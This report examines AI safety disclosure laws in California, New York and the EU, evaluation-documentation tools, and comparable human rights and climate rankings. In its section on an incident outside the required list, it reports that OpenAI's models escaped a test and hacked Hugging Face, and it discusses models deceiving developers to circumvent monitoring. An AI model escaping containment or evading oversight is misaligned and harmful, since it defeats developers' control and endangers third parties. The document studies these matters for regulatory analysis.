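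A published claim, even a brief one, also gives outsiders something to check. If a company writes that it tested a model before release, an employee, an auditor or a court may later find that it did not, which makes a false claim risky for the company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more general point that documentation and transparency help outsiders to scrutinise AI developers.

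*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* defends its checklist in a similar way, arguing that nobody can be held accountable for practices outsiders cannot observe. It would also have a committee log any information researchers withhold, along with the reason, who can see it, and a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. A yes/no item that checks for such a log entry could give some credit to a company that keeps a dangerous biological test private, whereas the transparency index's item on reproducible tests gives it none.

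These benefits depend on someone using the record. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, describes transparency as valuable mainly when it leads to accountability. One organisation that commented on the agency's work warned that disclosure requirements without consequences can be a "decoy". Others feared "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its product look better than it is.

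The claim must also be specific enough for evidence to contradict it. A leaked email could prove that a company did not test its model before release, but proving that the company did not "take safety seriously" would be much harder.

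## How much do AI disclosures written to a required list tell the reader?

AI companies used to decide for themselves what to put in their safety documents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to cover a list of topics, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union has a more demanding list, which companies can choose to follow.

A company that voluntarily describes its safety tests sets itself apart from companies that don't. If a required list makes every company describe them, readers learn little from the fact that one has done so and must rely on what the description says. How good the description has to be depends on how each requirement is worded and on who can object to a poor answer.

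### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires them to publish a safety framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside assessment, security, internal governance and the risks of using their own models internally.

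A company can describe how it approaches a subject even if its approach is bad. The word "adequacy" appears only once in the list, in the requirement to describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model. The company therefore judges adequacy itself and gives the public a description of its review procedure.

The law also requires a model report, which it calls a transparency report. Seven of the eleven items apply to every frontier developer: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company could answer all seven in half a page. Large developers must also provide "summaries" of the other four: their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and other steps taken under the framework.

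The section sets no minimum for a summary. A company could arguably summarise both an assessment and its result in 13 words: "We tested the model for biological risks before release and judged them acceptable." Under the law, companies are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in these reports.

California's legislators had considered stricter requirements. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one version would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". An earlier one would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially complied with its own protocol, but not whether the protocol was any good. The final law contains neither requirement.

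Some of the remaining duties are useful to readers. A company that redacts a document must, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some of their promises with little or no explanation. But a company can withdraw a promise if it gives a reason, and in February 2026 nothing in the section prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

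The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for making such a statement, breaking its own framework or failing to publish a "compliant document", and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

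The Attorney General could argue that a very vague framework doesn't describe anything and so doesn't comply. A court would have to decide how vague a framework can be and still comply. Proving that a company lied when it called its safeguards "appropriate" would be much harder. Neither section lets an official reject a clear framework because its danger thresholds are too high.

In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make in implementing the law. They describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. They also say the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

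### New York's RAISE Act

New York copied California's ten subjects but changed the wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This should make a one-sentence answer harder to defend in court. But a company can describe an inadequate safeguard in detail, and the law still requires only "summaries" of risk assessments in the model report.

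The original act, signed in December 2025, contained a test of adequacy. It barred large developers from deploying a model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required a yearly independent audit and a public, redacted version of the audit report. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 removed both, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. They also removed protections for employees who report safety concerns, who may be the only people able to say that a well-written framework is untrue. California's law has such protections.

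New York's legislature found that the public needs "standardized" disclosures, but the act requires no common format, tests or units. A new office in the state's financial regulator may fill this gap, because it can write rules and consider further publication requirements. Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar power. New York could therefore have the more informative documents, even though the two states' lists of required disclosures are nearly identical.

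Illinois has also passed such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All of these laws could be short-lived. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points to an order by President Trump directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the White House has urged Congress to override them.

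### The EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires much more. It covers *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. In the framework, they must justify as well as describe how they decide that a risk is acceptable.

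The model report must include "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For each relevant test, it must explain the elicitation and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Reed and colleagues had found that all three model reports they examined lacked similar information.

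However, companies send all this to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most advanced models. The public gets a "summarised version", and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The published version of a model report needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, so it could give as little detail as a Californian summary even though the AI Office has the full argument.

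Companies must assess at least once a year whether their own frameworks are adequate. The AI Office can form its own view, since the Code is partly meant to let it assess whether companies that rely on the Code comply with the law. Many of the Code's requirements call for "appropriate" measures, defined as suitable and necessary for their purpose, so checking compliance involves judging adequacy. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

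Judging whether a safeguard is appropriate takes far more expertise than checking that a report mentions one. The experts who led drafting of the chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and paying them well above normal government salaries.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary |
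| Framework | "describes how" the company "approaches" ten subjects | "describes in detail how" it "handles" the same ten | "state-of-the-art", with a justification of how it decides which risks are acceptable |
| Risk assessments in the model report | "summaries" | "summaries" | "detailed justification", test methods and samples |
| What the public sees | The documents, with any redactions | The documents, with any redactions | A summarised version, if necessary |
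| Who can object | Attorney General, in court | Attorney general, in court | AI Office |

### Two answers to the same item

Both state laws require large developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025, before either law applied, Amazon had already given specifics in nearly three pages on encryption and infrastructure, while xAI had written a generic sentence about "appropriate information security standards".

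A former employee could say whether Amazon really uses the measures it names, but xAI's sentence contains nothing that anyone could check. Under California's wording, xAI could claim to have addressed the subject, and the Attorney General could reply that it had not described a single practice. xAI's position would be considerably weaker under New York's wording, which includes the phrase "in detail".

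The EU Code requires a company to name the kinds of attackers it wants to keep out and explain how its measures would stop them. Even three pages on encryption would fall short if the company didn't state whether it was defending itself against criminals, its own staff or a foreign government.

Governance is another required subject where what a company writes matters more than whether it mentions the subject. Six months after California's law took effect, the AI Safety Index published its reviewers' criticism that xAI's framework gives nobody clear authority to act on its danger thresholds. The law requires companies to describe the governance practices that ensure they follow their frameworks, but not to give anyone the power to stop a release.

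Most of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 study were also weak on governance. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic's described a position similar to an executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

### An incident outside the list

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

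New York's definitions would leave a similar gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A company's framework must describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. The company could describe this at length without disclosing that a model had just circumvented oversight. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public sees only the description of the process.

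### What Evaluation Cards can check

Checking every document by hand is slow, and some researchers have automated part of the work. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, an online tool that collects published test results and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

To decide what a good report should contain, they reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who produce or use test results. Their software then runs four checks:

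- *Reproducibility*: does the result come with the settings someone would need to repeat the test?
- *Completeness*: how many of 28 documentation fields, such as the benchmark's purpose and known limitations, have an entry?
- *Provenance*: did the developer or an outsider report the result?
- *Comparability*: do different sources report noticeably different scores, and did they use different settings?

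The tool also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. It shows researchers which settings are missing and gives other readers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

In the reproducibility check, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. In the 180 cases where developers and outsiders both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and developers 0.0%.

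That zero probably reflects which sources the software searches as well as what developers write. Meta's report on its Code World Model gives both the temperature and the maximum answer length, but the databases the software searches may not include a developer's PDF.

The completeness figures have a similar problem. Many of the 28 recommended fields are filled from separate descriptions of the benchmarks, which another program generates from papers and websites, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 fields (10.7%), but it probably has no description in the database, so its score could be low even if it is well documented elsewhere.

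Comparing sources may be the most useful part, because readers can't do it from a single report. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of results from several organisations, scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores random variation. In an extreme case, a model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would get scores more than 5 points apart in over 40% of pairs of runs. Even so, a flagged difference gives readers a reason to check the settings.

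Evaluation Cards assigns no letter grades or pass marks. Reuel and colleagues describe the limitation of the completeness score as "adequacy not rigor". They apparently mean that it measures whether documentation exists, not whether the test is sound. A benchmark could have an entry in all 28 fields and still measure the wrong thing.

### Can software recognise boilerplate?

Software can check fairly reliably whether a developer has disclosed a temperature setting, because the developer either gives a number or doesn't. The number may be false, but it can't be vague. In a field for "known limitations", though, a developer could write something as vague as "results may not reflect real-world performance", which is true of almost any benchmark.

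Language models can read such sentences, but they may give high scores for the wrong qualities. This could explain why xAI scored so much higher in Mamirov and colleagues' automated system than in the transparency index.

A grader that reads one document at a time also lacks some of the evidence it needs to recognise boilerplate, because it doesn't see what other companies write. Software that reads all the frameworks together can at least count how many contain a given statement.

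Suppose that six of twelve companies have adequate practices, and that eleven of the twelve frameworks contain the same promise. Of the eleven companies that make the promise, five (45%) are adequate if the remaining company is adequate, and six (55%) are if it isn't. The promise is therefore almost uninformative, and the software can calculate this without data on which companies are adequate.

The method can't show that a rare promise distinguishes good companies from bad ones. A promise found in only three frameworks might come from three good companies, three bad ones or a mixture. Someone has to check whether the companies that make it behave differently from those that don't.

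Companies can also disguise shared wording. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR put an earlier version (METR, 2025) in the public domain, so anyone may copy it. A company could have a language model rewrite every sentence of it, and software that matches phrases would miss the resemblance. Software that compares meanings would do better, but might also flag careful companies that had independently adopted the same sensible practice.

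A framework copied from a template can still bind the developer, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with what they publish. A developer that copies a promise to let outside experts test each model before release has to arrange those tests or risk a fine, but one that copies only a sentence about taking testing seriously commits itself to almost nothing.

Before relying on an automated grader, researchers could test it on two versions of a specific, well-documented report. The second version would keep the original's length, headings and technical vocabulary but leave out the test results, named decision-makers and firm commitments. If the grader gave both versions similar scores, it would be measuring little more than whether the report covered the required list.

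## What have human rights rankings found about scoring policies and practice?

Rankings of companies' human rights practices, like ratings of AI safety, rely mostly on documents the companies wrote. The human rights rankings are several years older, so people have seen more of what happens when a high-scoring company turns out to have caused serious harm.

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark published its first ranking in 2017 and now belongs to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that rates 2,000 influential companies. The benchmark covers five industries with a high risk of abuses: food and agriculture, clothing, extractives (such as mining and oil), electronics manufacturing and car manufacturing. It is based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to practise *due diligence*. Due diligence means identifying the harms they might cause,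 assessing which are most serious, acting on them, checking whether the action worked and communicating with the people affected.

### How the benchmark scores a company

The scorers check what a company has published against a list of indicators. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024) counts a statement that the company "is committed to respecting" a right as a commitment, but not a statement that it "strives to ensure" respect for the right. SaferAI's scorers make a similar distinction between "will" and "may".

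Until 2023, a company could earn up to two points per indicator, in steps. It had to meet every requirement of the lower step before it could earn anything for the higher one. In 2024 the World Benchmarking Alliance dropped the steps, after complaints that the scoring was complex and hard to reproduce. Each indicator now consists of yes/no elements that count equally and don't depend on each other.

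For example, the indicator on acting on human rights risks has four elements. The company must:

- describe how it prevents, reduces or remedies its most serious human rights problems in its own operations;
- describe how it does so in its supply chain;
- give an example of a specific action "taken or to be taken" on one of these problems;
- describe how it involves the affected people in deciding what to do.

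Suppose the lower step had required the two descriptions of processes, and the higher step the example and the involvement of affected people. Under the old rules, a retailer that described both processes and nothing else would have earned one point out of two, or 50%. A carmaker that met everything except the element on its supply chain would have earned at most half a point, or 25%, because it had not completed the lower step. Under the new rules, the retailer still gets 50%, but the carmaker gets 75%, so their order reverses with no change in what either company disclosed.

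The steps made it harder for a company to earn credit for a good anecdote without a system behind it, but they also hid real work by companies that had one gap at the lower level. Under either rule, a company can get full marks without showing that anyone is safer, and it can use a plan to satisfy the element on specific actions.

### Serious allegations

The full method has a separate area, worth 20% of the total, for how companies respond to serious allegations. An allegation counts if an outside source names the company and the alleged harm was severe and happened within the last three years. One threshold is an accident that killed or seriously injured at least five people, where the company allegedly failed to apply safety principles.

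The scorers check whether the company responded publicly, whether it investigated and improved its systems, and whether it provided a remedy that satisfied the people affected. They do not judge whether the allegation is true. The three indicators count equally, so a company that publicly answers every point but does nothing more gets a third of the marks.

A company with no serious allegations gets the average of its scores in the other areas as its score for responding to allegations. There is no obvious alternative, since it has no response to grade, but the rule means that the same response to an allegation can lower one company's total and raise another's. If a company that scores 80% in every other area faces an allegation and only issues a detailed public reply, its total falls from 80 to about 71. In the same situation, the total of a company that scores 10% in every other area would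 rise from 10 to about 15.

The rule also gives a company's documents more influence when nobody has reported a problem. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) cautions that abuses may have occurred even where no allegations were recorded.

### The gap between commitments and action

The same report compares companies' first and most recent assessments between 2018 and 2023, using 96 requirements that changed little. The table shows the results alongside the weights in the full method and in the shortened 2026 edition described in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025).

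| Area | Requirements met, latest assessment | Change, in percentage points | Weight, full method | Weight, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | +6 | 5% | 8% |
| Board-level accountability | 21% | +7 | 5% | 8% |
| Management systems | 30% | +7 | 15% | 25% |
| Due diligence | 25% | +4 | 15% | 25% |
| Complaints and remedies | 28% | +6 | 20% | 34% |
| Practices, such as paying a living wage | 15% | +4 | 20% | Not scored |
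| Responses to serious allegations | – | – | 20% | Not scored |

Companies scored highest on policies and lowest on practices, partly because policy items are easier to meet. A company can meet a policy requirement with one sentence, whereas paying a living wage costs money.

The steps of due diligence are better evidence because they belong to a single process. In their latest assessments, 45% of companies identified human rights risks in their supply chains, but only 16% showed that they acted on the most serious ones, the same share as in their first assessments.

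The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Kick-starting 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger group of 2,000 companies. Nearly half have a code of conduct for suppliers, but only 338 identify human rights risks in their supply chains, 202 also assess them, and 130 also act on them.

An item on whether a company has a complaint channel no longer separates many companies in the benchmark, but an item on how the channel works would. By their latest assessments, 90% of companies had a channel for workers, and the share with one for outside communities had risen from 41% to 66%. But the share that published details such as response times had fallen to 14%, and only 6% explained how they had involved users in designing the channel or judging how well it worked.

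The World Benchmarking Alliance also has some evidence in favour of scoring processes. Improvements in management systems, such as training staff and naming a responsible manager, accounted for 47% of the variation in companies' improvement in other areas. Good systems may well lead to better practice, but the scorers took both sets of results from company documents, so a company that only started writing fuller reports would appear to improve in both.

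### Did high scorers handle allegations better?

The benchmark assessed responses to 870 serious allegations from 2018 onwards. Many companies did not respond, and most of those that did only acknowledged the issue, without talking to the people affected or providing a meaningful remedy. These totals don't show whether high scorers responded better than low scorers.

*Ranking for human rights?*, a 2022 case study of the benchmark, describes two well-known cases of high scorers causing severe harm. In one, a dam collapsed in 2019 at a mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, owned by the mining company Vale, killing 270 people. Vale had scored relatively well in the 2018 ranking. The organization behind the benchmark removed Vale's scores from the ranking and the public data, saying it would be wrong to keep showing the company as a relatively high performer.

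Rio Tinto, another mining company, was among the highest-ranked companies in 2019. In May 2020, while expanding a mine, it destroyed two sacred Aboriginal caves at Juukan Gorge, a 46,000-year-old site in Western Australia. Thirty-five Aboriginal and human rights groups called for Rio Tinto to lose its ranking, which they considered misleading to investors and disrespectful to the communities affected. This time the benchmark left the score in place and attached a statement about the destruction. Rio Tinto came second among extractive companies in the 2020 ranking.

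Two cases from one dangerous industry aren't enough to show that high scorers generally behave worse, or even that their scores are useless. Researchers would have to compare harms and responses across many companies with high and low scores, and allow for large mines attracting more scrutiny than small factories. Deleting a company's score after a disaster makes that comparison harder, because it removes the cases in which the ranking seems to have failed.

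### Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights scores technology and telecommunications companies on what they disclose about policies that affect users' privacy and freedom of expression. Rebecca MacKinnon founded the project in 2013, and its first index came out in November 2015, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights*.

Ranking Digital Rights divides each indicator into several elements and gives each element 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The indicator's score is the average of the elements that apply. If a company fully discloses one element, partly discloses a second and doesn't disclose a third, and a fourth doesn't apply, it scores 50.

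The researchers use two labels for elements that earn no credit. "No" means that the company has published something relevant but not what the element requires, while "no disclosure found" means that the researchers found nothing. Readers who check the label as well as the score can tell whether the company addressed the subject.

Companies also get no credit for undisclosed good practices. In its 2015 index, Ranking Digital Rights gave no credit for information that appeared only in media reports, except on one indicator. A company that quietly resists government demands for users' data could therefore score zero, the same as one that hands over everything. This is defensible for an index of disclosure, since users can't rely on a protection they don't know about.

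The project also makes no allowance for national laws. A company legally barred from publishing the government requests it receives would still lose points for not publishing them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more lenient towards developers whose data contracts forbid disclosure.

### The case against scoring policies

*Ranking for human rights?* argues that the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark encourages people to see policies and procedures as being as important as what happens to workers and communities. After a 2021 revision, the areas for policies and procedures made up 55% of the score, and the two performance areas made up 45%.

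The study cites several earlier critics. In 2015 James Harrison and Sharifah Sekalala warned that rankings based on companies' own reports could give their human rights performance a superficial legitimacy. Another researcher, Maher, pointed out that investors who rely on such rankings could unknowingly fund harmful practices. The Institute for Multi-Stakeholder Initiative Integrity objected to a proposal to give companies credit for joining voluntary initiatives, arguing that membership was too loosely connected to performance. The AI Safety Index faces the same problem when companies sign commitments and then fail to publish a safety framework.

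Damiano de Felice, also cited in the study, argues that indicators lead companies to produce information that might otherwise never have become available. A representative of the clothing company Next complained that the benchmark did not fully account for what companies were actually doing in their supply chains.

The benchmark's organisers accept much of this. They describe the results as "a proxy for good human rights management and not an absolute measure of performance", because nobody has agreed on units for measuring respect for human rights. They also say that a zero may mean only that they found no public information. They believe a public ranking gives companies a reason to improve and disclose more, because companies will compete for a high rank.

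They also changed the method in 2021, after consulting about 160 people and organisations. They gave more weight to practices and removed the separate area for transparency, which the reliance on public documents already covered. They also dropped an indicator that rewarded companies for promising to engage with the people they affect, and added actual engagement to other parts of the benchmark.

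That last change shows how much the wording of an item can matter. In 2020, 66% of companies had made the promise. In 2022, 71% scored zero on their approach to regularly engaging with affected people, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2022* (2022). The two groups of companies differ because the 2022 edition covered only three of the five industries, but some companies had probably been getting credit for a promise they could not show they had kept.

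### Laws that require a statement and laws that require action

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 shows how little a legal duty to publish can require. Businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on their steps against slavery and human trafficking in their operations and supply chains. A company's board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. But the Act only lists topics that the statement "may include", and a company that has taken no steps can comply by publishing a statement that says so.

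A yes/no item on whether a company has published a signed statement would therefore give the same point to a company that investigates its suppliers and to one that admits it does nothing. A page of general remarks about the evils of slavery would also satisfy the Act's formal requirements, though readers would learn less from it than from the admission.

Some countries, including France and Germany, require companies to carry out due diligence as well as report on it. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that 29% of companies based in countries with such laws acted on the human rights risks in their supply chains, up 11 percentage points since their first assessments. Elsewhere the figure was 14%, and it had fallen. The two groups differ in other ways, and companies under a legal duty may document their work more carefully, so the laws may not explain the whole gap. Nonbinding measures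 also seem to help. Japanese companies more than doubled their scores on due diligence steps over the period, which the Alliance attributes mainly to government guidelines issued in 2022.

### The rankings in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the World Benchmarking Alliance announced that the next edition of the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark would leave out company practices and responses to serious allegations, the two areas that measure performance. The Alliance called this a temporary adaptation to "current operational realities" and said that the remaining indicators matched investors' priorities and overlapped with another of its benchmarks. Performance's share of the score fell from 45% after the 2021 revision to 40% in the 2024 method, partly because some indicators moved to another area, and then to zero in the 2026 edition.

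Of the 65 remaining elements, 39 require a company to describe something, and none requires it to report how many people it has harmed. Even on the elements about remedies, a company that has found no harm it caused can earn the point by describing what it *would* do for victims.

In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark*, whose results came out in January 2026, Rio Tinto came third with 90 out of 100, behind the oil company Eni and the sportswear company Puma. It got full marks for complaints and remedies. Even the full method might not have lowered its score for Juukan Gorge, because allegations expire after three years unless new ones arise about the same events.

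The top ten companies averaged about 58% for policy commitments, 89% for due diligence and 94% for complaints and remedies. Policy usually scores higher than practice, and the reversal here is partly because a company needs high marks in the heavily weighted areas to reach the top ten. Several of the remaining policy items are also quite demanding, such as a commitment that all overtime is voluntary and paid at a higher rate. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on which items count as policy and which as practice.

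The gap persists in how companies treat suppliers. Of all the companies in the 2026 edition, 87% write human rights into supplier contracts, but only 39% commit to responsible purchasing, which includes paying suppliers on time and not pressuring them to lower prices. These companies were chosen because they had done better than others in their industries, so the average large company probably does worse.

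Another ranking, KnowTheChain, now puts more emphasis on what companies do in practice. It is run by the Business and Human Rights Centre and scored 45 food and drink companies on forced labour in 2026. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026) reports that American companies had the highest average for commitment and governance but fell below the global average on purchasing and remedies. Their overall average was 17 out of 100.

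Ranking Digital Rights joined the World Benchmarking Alliance in 2024 but has since become independent again. The Alliance's *2026 Benchmark Hub* includes an assessment of 14 technology and 12 telecommunications companies on 37 indicators of governance, privacy and freedom of expression.

In January 2026, the World Benchmarking Alliance reported that 38% of major technology companies had published ethical principles for AI, but that none had disclosed the results of an assessment of how their AI systems affect human rights.

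## What have climate rankings found about disclosure and substance?

In climate rankings, a company can report its emissions clearly and still have a weak plan for cutting them, but a company that reports poorly seldom gets credit for a strong plan. *Substance* here means a company's actual emissions and the strength of its plans to cut them. Climate is useful for comparing disclosure with substance because greenhouse gas emissions, unlike respect for human rights, have an agreed unit, the tonne.

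### Letters that counted disclosures

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) writes guidelines for reports on companies' environmental and social effects. Under the guidelines it published in 2006, a company could give its own report a letter, called an application level:

- C meant that the report covered at least 10 performance indicators, with at least one each on economic, social and environmental matters.
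- B meant at least 20 indicators, plus a description of how the company manages each area.
- A meant all the core indicators, or a reason for each omission.

Companies added a plus sign if an outside firm had checked the report.

One core indicator was total greenhouse gas emissions, and a company that reported ten million tonnes met it as fully as one that reported ten thousand. A heavy polluter with a long report could therefore get an A+ while a clean company with a short report got a C.

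GRI warned that the levels were not an opinion on a company's performance or on the quality of its information. But they looked like school grades, and some readers took them that way. In its next guidelines, in May 2013, GRI replaced the letters with two options, "core" and "comprehensive". These words also describe how much a company reports, but few people would read "comprehensive" as praise for its environmental record.

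### CDP's ladder

CDP, a nonprofit that sends companies a yearly environmental questionnaire, has scored companies since 2010 and still uses letters, from D- to A. It describes the scale as a journey from disclosure (the D grades) through awareness of environmental issues (C) and management of them (B) to leadership (A).

According to BSI, the British standards body, to enter any band above disclosure a company must earn enough points and also meet all of that band's essential criteria.

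Suppose the management band required a complete figure for emissions from purchased electricity. A company that had halved its emissions but left out this figure would stay at C, while a rival with rising emissions and complete answers could get a B. The criterion is invented, but CDP does score companies this way. The old human rights benchmark similarly held companies back for one gap at a lower step.

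CDP's ladder makes it hard to get a high grade with one impressive project and no basic data. But a C can mean either missing information or missing action, and someone who sees only the letter can't tell which. CDP gives each company a breakdown by category, which helps the company find out what went wrong.

According to CDP, an A also reflects several things at once, including how detailed and comprehensive a company's answers are and the company's awareness, management methods and progress. CDP's method therefore assesses much more than GRI's, which counted disclosures, but readers still can't tell from the letter how much of it a company earned by writing good answers.

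### Levels for management, and a separate rating for carbon

The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), which large investors set up in January 2017, gives companies two separate ratings. The *Methodology report* (2023) from the TPI Centre, whose researchers work at the London School of Economics, describes both.

The first rating, for management quality, uses up to 23 indicators to place a company on a level from 0 to 5, according to LSEG's *Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) Management Quality Scores*. The indicators are yes/no questions, and a company generally needs a yes to every question on one level before it can reach the next.

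One of the questions is whether the company has set numerical targets for reducing its emissions. A numerical target may require only a small reduction. The Brazilian meat company JBS aims to cut the emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output) of its own operations and purchased energy by 30% by 2030. But 97% of its reported emissions come from elsewhere in its supply chain or from the use of its products. Hans, Smit and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* that, even on a generous reading, the target would reduce JBS's total emissions by only about 1%.

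TPI's second rating, carbon performance, is meant to detect this. The researchers compare a company's current emissions intensity, and the intensity its targets imply for later years, with the path its industry must follow to meet international climate goals. For example, Ford's path for 2027 was not aligned with any of the goals. Its path was aligned with national governments' pledges for 2035 and with the most ambitious goal, limiting warming to 1.5°C, for 2050.

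Ford was not unusual. Hans and colleagues compared five carmakers in June 2025. All five got the 1.5°C rating for 2050, and none did better than "National Pledges" for 2027. The 2050 rating largely measures promises that today's managers will not have to keep, so the ratings for nearer dates are better evidence of substance.

Oil and gas companies in the carbon ratings reduced their emissions intensity the least between 2020 and 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Shipping was the only industry below its 1.5°C path, mainly because of two large firms with ambitious targets.

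### Yes, partial or no

Climate Action 100+ is an investor coalition that presses the highest-emitting companies to change. Its benchmark, launched in 2021, has a disclosure part and an alignment part. Assessors mark each disclosure item yes, partial or no, and the *CA100+ Benchmark v2.2 Disclosure Framework Methodology* (2025) presents the results as traffic lights.

The item on board oversight, for example, has covered both evidence that the board or one of its committees oversees climate risks and a named board member responsible for them. A company with a committee but no named person would get a partial score. By the 2025 edition, 91% of the companies had disclosed evidence of board-level oversight, according to Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026).

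Separate research groups produce the alignment part by looking at what companies do or plan to do. One of them, InfluenceMap, assesses lobbying. Climate Action 100+ reports that only 2% of companies met InfluenceMap's overall criteria for supporting the goals of the Paris Agreement in 2025, down from 4% in 2024. The drop came from lobbying through industry associations, which a company can pay for while its own statements still support those goals.

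The 91% and the 2% concern different subjects, so the gap between them does not show how much companies exaggerate. The coal results are a better test because they concern a single decision. *Companies’ Climate Ambition Contrasted By Lack Of Detailed Action Plans*, from the Australasian investor group IGCC, reports the benchmark's 2023 findings on electricity companies. Of those assessed, 23% had closed their coal plants or announced closures in time for a 1.5°C path. Another 29% had announced they would retire all their coal plants, but too late for that path.

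Of these companies, 52% would pass a yes/no item on whether they have announced an end to their coal use. Only 23% would pass if the item also required an end date consistent with 1.5°C. The second item is also yes/no, but it includes a judgment of whether the date is adequate.

The benchmark's website used to show disclosure and alignment results under separate tabs. In 2025, Climate Action 100+ (2025) combined them into a single framework, so readers who look up a company now see both.

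The coalition has since moved further towards judging substance. In April 2026, Climate Action 100+ (2026) announced that the World Benchmarking Alliance would take over assessing governance and absolute emissions. Climate Action 100+'s *Methodologies* describes the Alliance's method as a test of the credibility of a company's plan to move to a low-carbon economy, and lists performance among the areas it covers.

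### Transparency and integrity side by side

The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor goes furthest in separating disclosure from substance. NewClimate Institute, a German nonprofit, gives each company one rating for *transparency* and one for *integrity*, both on a five-point scale from very poor to high. Hans and colleagues define transparency as how far a company publishes the information outsiders need to understand its approach, and integrity as the quality, credibility and comprehensiveness of that approach.

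The 2025 edition covers 20 companies in four industries. The table shows the overall ratings of 15 of them, taken from Hans and colleagues, NewClimate Institute's chapters on carmakers and technology companies, and FashionUnited's *Tepid efforts dominate when it comes to corporate climate action*.

| Transparency | Integrity | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Moderate | H&M, Inditex, Stellantis |
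| Moderate | Moderate | adidas, Apple, Google |
| Moderate | Poor | lululemon, Mars |
| Poor | Poor | Amazon, General Motors, Nestlé |
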